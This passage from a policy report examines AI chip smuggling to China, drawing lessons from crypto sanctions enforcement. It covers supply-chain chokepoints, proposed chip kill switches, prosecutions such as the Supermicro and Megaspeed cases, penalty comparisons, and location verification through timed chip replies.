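| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Limits new factories, with no effect on finished chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD; some cloud companies design their own | Stops new sales of that design |
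| Manufacture | TSMC for nearly all leading AI chips | Stops production for a customer |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for nearly all of it | Leaves a finished processor with little use for AI |
| Servers | A handful, including Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn | Stops a sale to a particular buyer |
| Distribution and resale | Many, some of them set up for one deal | Sends the buyer to another seller |

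Once the servers are sold, an enforcer has to deal with dozens of resellers and cloud companies instead of perhaps a dozen companies. Closing one reseller or cloud company does little if another has stock. Enforcers have the same problem with small crypto brokers.

Even a company with few or no competitors at its stage of the supply chain may not know whom to refuse. In October 2024 TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips. No other company could have made them at that scale and quality, yet a customer was able to get them from TSMC by giving a false account of itself.

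A crypto exchange deals directly with the person converting the money, so it can both question and refuse them. In the chip supply chain, these abilities are mostly split between companies. TSMC can stop producing a chip but never meets the final user, while a reseller in Malaysia may know exactly who wants the server and has a commercial reason not to ask questions. Server makers come closest to having both abilities, because they know the buyer's name, the delivery address and often who will install the machines. An enforcer with limited staff should probably start with them.

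### Whether a sold chip should have an off-switch

Once a server has been diverted to an unauthorized site, the chip's maker can do little about it. Nvidia can refuse to repair the chips, but they keep running.

Engineers have proposed two ways of changing this. A maker could send a signal that shuts a chip down, but this works only if the chip is connected to a network. Or each chip could carry a licence that expires, and slow down or stop unless its owner renews it. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed the second in a 2024 report for CNAS, a think tank. Fist also co-wrote the smuggling estimate that CNAS later published. The three argue that a licence needs no secret monitoring or back door, and that leading chips already contain many of the security features involved.

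Nvidia opposes any such control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could find. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip designed to let the government decode messages, in which researchers soon found flaws. Owners can already wipe a stolen phone remotely, but Reber said that feature is different because the owner chooses and controls it. He also argued that foreign buyers would stop trusting American hardware. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia said the chip had no back doors.

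The security objection is strong, because anyone holding a key that could stop AI chips around the world would be a target for the people who robbed Binance. According to Chowdhary, those thieves got in through an employee's compromised computer and the company's internal AI tool, took over two engineers' access and from there reached the system that signs withdrawals. Supporters can reply that Nvidia already guards such keys, since its processors accept only firmware that the company has signed. The harm a stolen key can do also depends on the design. A thief with the key to a shutdown signal can turn off a hospital's servers. If chips rely on expiring licences instead, the thief can only issue licences that should have been refused. An attack on the office that issues licences could still cause trouble for lawful owners, but they would have until the next expiry date to sort it out.

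It is much less certain that the switch would keep working if the chip's owner were determined to disable it. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected crypto mining, so that more of them would reach gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely. A control meant for export enforcement would be engineered more carefully than this commercial measure on a consumer product, but it would also face engineers working for a state, with physical access to the chip and years to work on it.

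The stablecoin record gives Nvidia's critics some support on trust. People in the business know that Tether can freeze USDT and Circle can freeze USDC, yet Weeks and Kharif report that these two tokens still make up 86 percent of stablecoins in circulation. Ordinary users have accepted this power because they want dollars and don't expect to be targeted. Those who do expect it have looked for other tokens, and Russian importers now have A7A5. If chips followed the same pattern, buyers in most countries would complain but keep buying, while China would move faster towards its own suppliers. But a cautious foreign government has more to worry about with chips, because a mistaken shutdown could stop a bank or a power company, while a mistaken freeze blocks one person's savings.

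If the technical problems could be solved, a switch would suit chips better than tokens in one respect. Money can leave an address in seconds, so a freeze that comes a day late may catch nothing, but moving a smuggled server would not stop it from being switched off. If a chip is useful for five years and investigators need six months to establish that it is in the wrong hands, switching it off then still removes nine-tenths of its working life. Investigators would need to know which chip to switch off, however. An expiring licence has the same requirement, because a front company would apply for the renewal on the smuggler's behalf. Both designs would therefore first need a way to check where a chip is running. Neither would work on hardware already in use, including the chips already smuggled into China.

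### Refusing early because nobody can correct later

The crypto evidence supports putting strong pressure on suppliers wherever there are few of them. For chips, these are the designer, the foundry, the memory makers and, above all, the server makers. The evidence gives no reason to expect that anyone can undo a bad sale, so sellers should demand more proof before they sell.

Tether can freeze an address on suspicion and release it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The blacklist study dropped 102 of Circle's 341 addresses when it filtered out lifted freezes, so Circle seems to have reversed nearly a third, though some of these were tests. Because freezes are reversible, an issuer can act on thin evidence. A server maker that wrongly refuses an order loses one sale, but if it wrongly approves one, the chips are out of reach for years. It can therefore reasonably ask an unknown distributor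 for more evidence than a bank would ask of a new customer, even if this delays honest buyers.

A company that rents out computing power instead of selling the machines can close a customer's account at any time. The developer of a closed AI model can do the same as long as nobody steals the weights.

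## Make companies screen customers, and prosecute those who evade

A company loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer, so governments give it a reason to refuse by punishing companies that serve the wrong people. The biggest test of this in crypto was the case against the exchange Binance, which agreed in 2023 to pay the United States about $4.3 billion, largely for failing to check who its customers were. No seller of AI chips has faced anything similar, although American prosecutors have charged a growing number of smugglers.

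### What Binance knew about its customers

Binance opened in 2017 and within months was the world's largest crypto exchange. For most of its first four years, a customer could open an account with an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, worth about $100,000 in the spring of 2021, without showing identification. Binance began to require identification from new customers in August 2021 but let existing ones trade without it until May 2022.

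When Binance later pleaded guilty, it admitted that senior managers had known it served people in Iran and other sanctioned places. They also knew it served Americans, and helped some of the largest American customers hide their locations. One compliance employee joked in a message that Binance should put up a banner for people who found it too hard to launder drug money. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, some involving Hamas and al-Qaeda.

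An exchange's software matches buy orders with sell orders regardless of who placed them. Binance did nothing to keep American and Iranian orders apart, so Americans inevitably traded with Iranians. Prosecutors counted $898 million of such trades between January 2018 and May 2022. Because Binance had caused Americans to break American law, the United States had a sanctions case against it, even though the company claimed to have no headquarters.

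### The settlement and the flows afterwards

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. It agreed to forfeit $2.5 billion and pay a $1.8 billion fine. The same day, FinCEN announced a $3.4 billion penalty and OFAC a $968 million one, but these overlapped heavily with the criminal payment. Binance also agreed to leave the American market and accept outside monitors, who would examine its records and report to the government. The Justice Department's monitor had a three-year term and FinCEN's a five-year term.

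Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and chief executive, resigned and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain anti-money-laundering controls. He paid a $50 million fine and served four months in prison in 2024, though prosecutors had asked for three years. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Binance was negotiating an early end to the Justice Department's monitoring, and on 23 October President Trump pardoned Zhao. Binance did not get its penalty back, but after the pardon an executive at another exchange could reasonably conclude that the personal risk had fallen.

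The best evidence on what changed comes from Binance's transfers with Iranian exchanges. Reuters reported in 2022 that about $7.8 billion had moved between Binance and Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, since 2018, or roughly $130 million a month. Binance says its direct transfers with the main Iranian exchanges were about $4 million in January 2024 and $0.1 million in January 2026. If both figures are right, most of the fall came before the monitors could have had much effect. The identity checks that Binance introduced in 2021 and 2022, while American investigators were asking for its records, probably explain much of the fall.

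Direct transfers are the easiest to stop, however, since the exchange needs only a list of Iranian addresses. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Binance's investigators had found more than $1 billion reaching Iran-linked parties through the exchange between March 2024 and August 2025, and that the company then fired several of the investigators. Binance denied breaking sanctions and denied firing anyone for raising concerns. If the investigators were right, Iranian users had switched to accounts and addresses that didn't look Iranian. Liability appears to have made it much harder for sanctioned users to use Binance openly, but the monitors did not shut them out.

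### Three people linked to Supermicro

The largest chip case so far concerns Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, the Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the Washington Times (2026), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers containing Nvidia chips, and that the defendants then had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China without a licence. They say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

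Prosecutors also accuse the group of falsifying records and setting up dummy servers to fool auditors, using a hair dryer to attach serial numbers (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). If this is true, auditors were checking where the servers were, and the check failed because the people being checked included one of the company's own founders.

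Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 after a defence lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to the company.

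The Washington Times suggested that the government's change of policy could make the case harder to prosecute. The indictment covers Nvidia's H200, which the United States began to license for China case by case in January 2026. But it also covers the more powerful B200, and the defendants are accused of shipping without any licence. Sun's plea came nine months after the policy change.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's checks

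Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, has bought far more Nvidia hardware than the customers in most smuggling cases. It reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth from 2023 onwards, including more than 136,000 processors (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). American officials suspect that some of these chips went to China. Nobody has announced charges against the company.

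The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official account of the inquiry. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. On this account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records. If the inquiry began early in 2024, that was more than a year after the government first became suspicious.

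Bloomberg's reporting, summarized in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, raises doubts about how well the ban worked. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. The records don't establish who supplied them, and an independent distributor may have filled an older order. Nvidia had also told American officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it did. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators to check the hardware, but two of them said they had none of Megaspeed's machines.

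Nvidia has also given differing accounts of its decision. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told no. A company spokesman now says that the ban dates from June 2025. Both can be true if Nvidia stopped selling by choice, but Megaspeed kept its status as an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. A bank that closed an account on suspicion of sanctions evasion but kept listing the customer as a partner would be expected to explain why.

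In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China has denied the espionage claims. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. No public evidence shows that the relationship influenced Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed, and the board is still investigating. When Huang was reinstated, Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls and a search for its first chief compliance officer. Large banks have had chief compliance officers for many years.

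Better screening would not have stopped every worrying sale. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 2026) identifies two American customers with Chinese owners. Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy advanced chips freely (FDD, *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026), so a perfect ownership check would have found nothing illegal about the sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says Nvidia sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military with Commerce's approval (Appel, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, 2026). That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

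### The smaller rings

Court papers in the smaller cases describe how smugglers get past sellers who do ask questions. Most of the accounts below are allegations.

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation by prosecutors in Texas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors say more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. They also charged Fanyue Gong, whose workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and shipped the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, the head of an American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company,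 allegedly told inspectors not to mention China. Authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips.

In the Florida case, four defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four shipments. Two carried 400 older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. The defendants received $3.89 million from China. A supplier that checked the buyer's business would have wondered why a real estate company wanted data centre processors, though one of the defendants allegedly supplied chips himself, through his own electronics company.

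On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, EarthMade allegedly received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the cargo, so the payments were a better clue than the export documents. EarthMade's bank could have noticed them, but the server makers that supplied EarthMade probably could not.

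Screening worked in one case that Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reconstructs from court records. In October 2023, three business partners allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, using false certificates that named buyers in Thailand. One supplier's compliance checks stopped the order. The group then tried to buy another 500 servers, and that deal failed too. But the group was still looking for business in March 2024, when one partner allegedly drafted a sales pitch that described the trade with China and another told him to delete every reference to it.

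### Penalties compared

In two recent cases, penalties on companies were only about two to three times the value of the forbidden sales. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, admitted in July 2025 that its employees had transferred technology to a Chinese military university whose supercomputers, according to the United States, support nuclear simulations. Cadence paid BIS a civil penalty of $95 million. With criminal fines and forfeiture, the net total was about $140 million, on sales of about $45 million. Gerut reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip factory equipment, paid $252 million in February 2026 for shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

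| Company | Forbidden business | Penalty on the company | Penalty per dollar of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $898 million of trades between Americans and Iranians | $4.3 billion, including for money-laundering failures | $4.80 |
| Cadence | About $45 million | About $140 million | $3.10 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | $2.00 |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion alleged | None; not charged | None |

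The last column understates the difference between Binance and the exporters. Binance's standard fee was 0.1 percent from each side of a trade, so it earned perhaps $1.8 million on the $898 million in trades. OFAC's $968 million penalty alone was more than 500 times that. Applied Materials paid a fine of twice the price of the equipment it sold. Only part of that price was profit, so the fine was more than twice its profit, but probably less than ten times.

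The law explains much of this. In 2023 the maximum civil penalty for a sanctions violation was the greater of about $357,000 and twice the transaction's value. OFAC counted 1.67 million violations by Binance, most of them small trades, so the maximum came to more than $590 billion. BIS uses a similar formula, but exporters sell equipment in a few large orders, for which the maximum is twice the order's value. An exporter can therefore calculate its maximum civil fine before it ships, which Binance could not usefully have done.

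### A deterrence sum

Prosecutors have brought charges over roughly 20 percent of the smuggled chip trade by value, which is a starting point for estimating the risk of punishment that a smuggler or seller weighs against profit. The charged cases above total about $3 billion, with $2.5 billion from the Supermicro case, $300 million from EarthMade, $160 million from Gatekeeper and a few million from Florida. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which would be worth about $14.4 billion at the $31,000 a chip implied by the largest indictment.

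That figure is generous because it treats every allegation as true and counts attempted exports and the full price of the servers as smuggled chips. Some of EarthMade's sales also date from 2023. Epoch AI's 90 percent range, priced the same way, runs from about $6 billion to $35 billion, which gives a share between 8 and 47 percent. Without the Supermicro case, the central figure drops to 3 percent. Epoch AI based part of its estimate on public allegations and a guess that investigators detect 25 percent of diversion, so a result near 20 percent partly reflects that guess. Later charges over smuggling in 2025 would raise the share.

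Suppose anyone caught pays a fine of twice the value of the chips, as Applied Materials did, and keeps the profit. The expected fine then equals the profit when the chance of being caught is half the profit margin.

| Seller | Profit on $100 of chips | Chance of a fine that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker at an ordinary margin, assumed to be 10 percent | $10 | 5% |
| Smuggler reselling at one and a half times the legal price | $50 | 25% |
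| Smuggler reselling at twice the legal price | $100 | 50% |

The resale prices are ones that Epoch AI considers possible, and the table ignores the smuggler's costs. At a 20 percent chance of a fine, a server maker would lose an average of $40 for every $10 it earned, while the smugglers would still profit. Nobody can collect twice the value of a $160 million business from a one-man trading company anyway, so deterrence has to come from prison. If a fifth of smugglers each served five years, the average smuggler would serve one year, while profits might reach millions of dollars per order. For people who stay outside the United States, as Chang has, the expected sentence is close to zero.

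This calculation suggests that fines would work best on the server makers, but only if the government imposes them. In these cases, it has not penalized any company that designed the diverted chips or built the servers. Supermicro may have been a victim of its own staff, as it maintains. But doubling the maximum fine changes little while the chance of a company being penalized is close to zero. Regularly fining companies modest amounts for skipping checks would probably do more to deter them.

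### The agency that has to do it

BIS is small for this job. In 2024 CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reported that it had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year, and that chips were one of hundreds of categories it handled. Since then, Gerut reports, Congress has added $44 million, and the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. The request is about a tenth of what Binance agreed to pay. In the twelve months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China, so the case for more investigators is easy to make on financial grounds alone.

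More staff won't help if their superiors hold them back, and some staff say this has happened. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) cites a source who says cases "died inside Commerce" and investigators turned to the FBI. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects related claims, mostly from unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel allegedly wrote to the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the official in charge of BIS, and they declined to meet. The Justice Department later requested and took over the inquiry. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book" and has been enforcing its rules aggressively.

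Binance had monitors inside the company for years, while Nvidia's new committee answers only to Nvidia's board. The Justice Department negotiated with Binance over ending the monitoring early, so it may not be keen to put monitors in chip companies. But monitors would spare BIS some work, because the monitored company pays for them.

### Whether bank-style liability would work for chip sellers

*It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that chip firms should follow the example of banks in compliance. Large banks often employ thousands of compliance staff because they have learned that failure is expensive. TD Bank, for example, paid almost $2 billion over weak controls against money laundering. The essay calls for much higher penalties and for companies to audit their customers and their customers' customers.

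Chip companies' most serious objection is that a server maker, unlike a bank, may deal with a buyer only once and has no right to enter the building where the machines end up. According to Gerut, Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser also argued, in a Texas lawsuit by Ukrainians injured in Russian airstrikes, that they should not have to answer for sales they did not make. Heavy fines can also lead companies to drop customers who cost more to check than they bring in. Banks have done this to charities and money-transfer firms, and server makers would probably do it to small buyers in Malaysia, some of whom would turn to Chinese suppliers.

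Nvidia also argues that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, but this argument is weaker. Smuggled chips probably supply between a quarter and a third of the AI computing power in China, so many buyers evidently manage without Nvidia's help.

The objection about one-off sales is a reason to limit the liability, and it applies to some sellers more than others. Server makers know where they deliver and may sell the same buyers parts afterwards. Megaspeed, for example, bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware over more than two years. The law could require sellers with continuing customers to check who owns the buyer, who is paying, and, some months later, whether the machines are still where they should be. They would be fined for skipping a check or ignoring the results. A seller that had made all the checks and acted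 on what it found would owe nothing when a chip went missing, so it would have less reason to drop every small customer.

The Supermicro allegations suggest that whoever makes the final check should not report to the sales department, and should test the machines instead of reading the labels. The $170 million order suggests another gap, that a ring turned away by one supplier can go to the next. A 2001 American law lets banks share suspicions of money laundering. Server makers would need a similar law that also protects them from lawsuits by customers they wrongly suspect.

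A small reseller set up for one deal has no reputation to protect and little money to lose, so the threat of a fine will not make it screen customers. Prosecutors have to pursue the owners of such firms one at a time, as they did with small crypto brokers, and larger sellers have to refuse to supply these firms.

BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which is a heavier threat than fines. The threat is credible against a small distributor but much less so against Nvidia, because American AI companies and allied governments depend on Nvidia's chips. Binance was easier for Washington to punish because it had few defenders in American politics in 2023 and American customers could easily replace it.

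Developers of closed AI models can cut off a customer at any time, so they are better placed than chip sellers to screen like banks. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms from China and other unsupported countries, a threshold close to the one OFAC uses for blocked companies. A front company can still open an account under someone else's name, as Iranian users allegedly did at Binance. Screening also doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights, so developers would have to be liable for poor security as well as for serving the wrong people.

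## Trace where the money or the chip went

Screening lets some customers through, as it did at Binance and Megaspeed, so enforcers also have to trace where the money or the chips went. Enforcers tracing money on a blockchain have to identify who controls an address, while those tracing chips have to find out where the chips are.

### From an address to a name

Tracing starts with the same clusters of addresses that analytics firms use to estimate totals. The oldest method of building these clusters relies on wallets holding bitcoin in separate amounts. If a payer has 2 bitcoin at one address and 3 at another and wants to send 4.5, the payment has to draw on both addresses, so analysts assign both to the same owner. They call this the common-spending heuristic.

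The leftover 0.5 bitcoin returns to the payer as change, often at a new address. An analyst who can identify the change address can add it to the cluster too. This guess is riskier, because mistaking a supplier's address for change puts the payer and the supplier in the same cluster.

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn et al., 2013) used common spending alone to group about 12 million addresses into 5.5 million clusters. To find out who owned them, the researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and gambling sites and noted which addresses those businesses used. Because one labelled address labels its whole cluster, these transactions identified the owners of about 1.8 million addresses.

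On Ethereum each payment comes from a single address, so analysts can't link addresses by finding them used together in one payment. Instead, they look at the deposit addresses that exchanges assign to customers. If two addresses pay into the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer.

Investigators identify a person by following the money to an exchange, then subpoenaing the account holder's identity documents, bank details and login records. In a May 2022 opinion, Zia Faruqui, a federal magistrate judge in Washington, described a case in which prosecutors accused an American of sending more than $10 million in bitcoin to a sanctioned country. They had identified the suspect by combining exchange records with emails, bank records and the bitcoin ledger.

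Address clusters can be wrong because some privacy software combines several strangers' payments into one transaction, which breaks the assumption that addresses spent together belong to the same owner. At the trial of Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted in 2024 of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog, a Chainalysis witness knew of no scientific evidence on how accurate the company's software was, but the judge admitted the results. A cluster is therefore safer as grounds for a subpoena than as proof on its own.

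### Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest crypto theft until the Binance theft of October 2026. The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. Bybit's staff saw what looked like a routine transfer on their screens, and by signing it they gave the thieves control of the wallet.

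Investigators quickly attributed the theft to North Korea. About five hours after it happened, the investigator ZachXBT, who later criticized Circle, published evidence linking the thieves' test transactions and wallets to North Korea's Lazarus hacking group. Five days after the theft, the FBI also blamed North Korea, published a list of addresses and asked exchanges and other services to refuse transactions with them.

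Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that by 4 March the thieves had turned 83 percent of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over nearly 7,000 addresses. Most of the ether went through THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains and has no company in charge. Some of the people who run its computers voted to stop trading ether, but others soon overturned the vote. Another 16 percent went through eXch, a swap service that asked for no identification and refused Bybit's request for help. German police shut down eXch that spring and seized €34 million.

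On 21 April Zhou reported that 3.8 percent of the stolen money, about $55 million, had been frozen. Another 27.6 percent had disappeared into mixers and similar services. The remaining 68.6 percent, almost $1 billion, was still traceable, so anyone could look up the addresses it had reached. Bybit had also offered a 10 percent bounty for help recovering the money, but only 70 of the 5,443 reports it received in two months were valid.

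More people watching the stolen money would have made little difference, because tracing stops money only if it reaches someone who can refuse or freeze it before it moves on. Much of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, whereas Bybit's losses were almost all in ether, which has no issuer. Identifying the thieves didn't help much either, since North Korea won't hand them over. The published addresses did make the money harder to spend at exchanges that follow the rules, but that was a small setback for North Korea compared with $1.5 billion.

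### Timing a chip's reply

No ledger records where chips go, but engineers can design chips to provide evidence of their location. In the leading proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a message is sent to it, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and every piece of network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it appear nearer because they can't speed up the signal. A cautious enforcer would allow for radio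 links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond and would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the chip's approved location is from a prohibited one. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to answer a Singaporean server over fibre, and a 10-millisecond reply rules it out. Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, a round trip of about a third of a millisecond.

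Satellite positioning would be more precise, but it doesn't work inside data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, and it is easier to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version using timed replies would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a firmware update could add the feature to chips already sold, provided their owners install it.

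The secret key is the weak point. A smuggler can't have a computer in Kuala Lumpur forward the question to a chip in Shenzhen, because the detour would add about 25 milliseconds. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would let the computer in Kuala Lumpur answer by itself. They propose identifying each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but a working system would have to tell apart millions of chips, many of the same model, which is much harder.

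### Serial numbers and site visits

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on the machines with the seller's records. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants defeated this check by attaching serial numbers to dummy servers. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes the dummies as non-functional replicas, so an inspector who tried to switch on the machines and read the serial number from each chip electronically could have detected the dummies.

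Inspectors can usually detect a large diversion by checking a random sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing and an inspector asks to see 30 chosen at random from the sales list, the chance that all 30 are there is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the inspector will probably see nothing wrong.

Chip inspections must leave the owner no time to prepare. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, so a company could bring in machines before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to prevent such preparation. Enforcement staff are also scarce. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

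American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a box can expose a smuggling route, but not where the server goes after someone unpacks it and throws the box away.

### The CSET comparison

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged methods of locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. The table adds each method's most obvious blind spots.

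| Method | What it can detect | Blind spot | Met CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Chips missing from a site that day | Machines borrowed for the visit | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | Chips the owner can't produce | Chips brought back for the check | No |
| Video inspection | Missing machines | Staged or altered footage | No |
| Inventory software | Chips that stop reporting | False reports from the owner's own computers | No |
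| Satellite positioning | A precise location | Poor reception indoors, faked signals | No |
| Network connections | Chips on an unexpected network | Traffic routed through another country | No |
| Timed replies | Chips too far from a trusted server | Chips kept offline, stolen keys | Yes |

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario, probably because a software check costs little more for a million chips than for a thousand, while every inspection requires someone to travel. Feldgoise still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results, and thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

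Neither method can identify the person using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location is lawful in both cases. Location is still useful, because the defendants in the American smuggling cases are accused of physically moving machines to China. But stricter location checks will push Chinese companies towards renting chips abroad.

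A failed check also gives investigators only a lead. BIS can't send officers into a Chinese data centre to retrieve a server, but it can stop the next sale. If a front company plans to buy 2,000 chips a month for a year and investigators act on missing replies after three months, 6,000 chips are lost but the sale of the other 18,000 is prevented. The check helps much less against a company that places one large order and disappears.

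### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Congress may soon require some of these checks. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and Senator Tom Cotton has sponsored a version in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Alvarez & Marsal, *AI Technology Export Enforcement*, 2026). By July its backers were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections.

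Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The final text of the defence bill was due within days, and Congress still had to vote on it.

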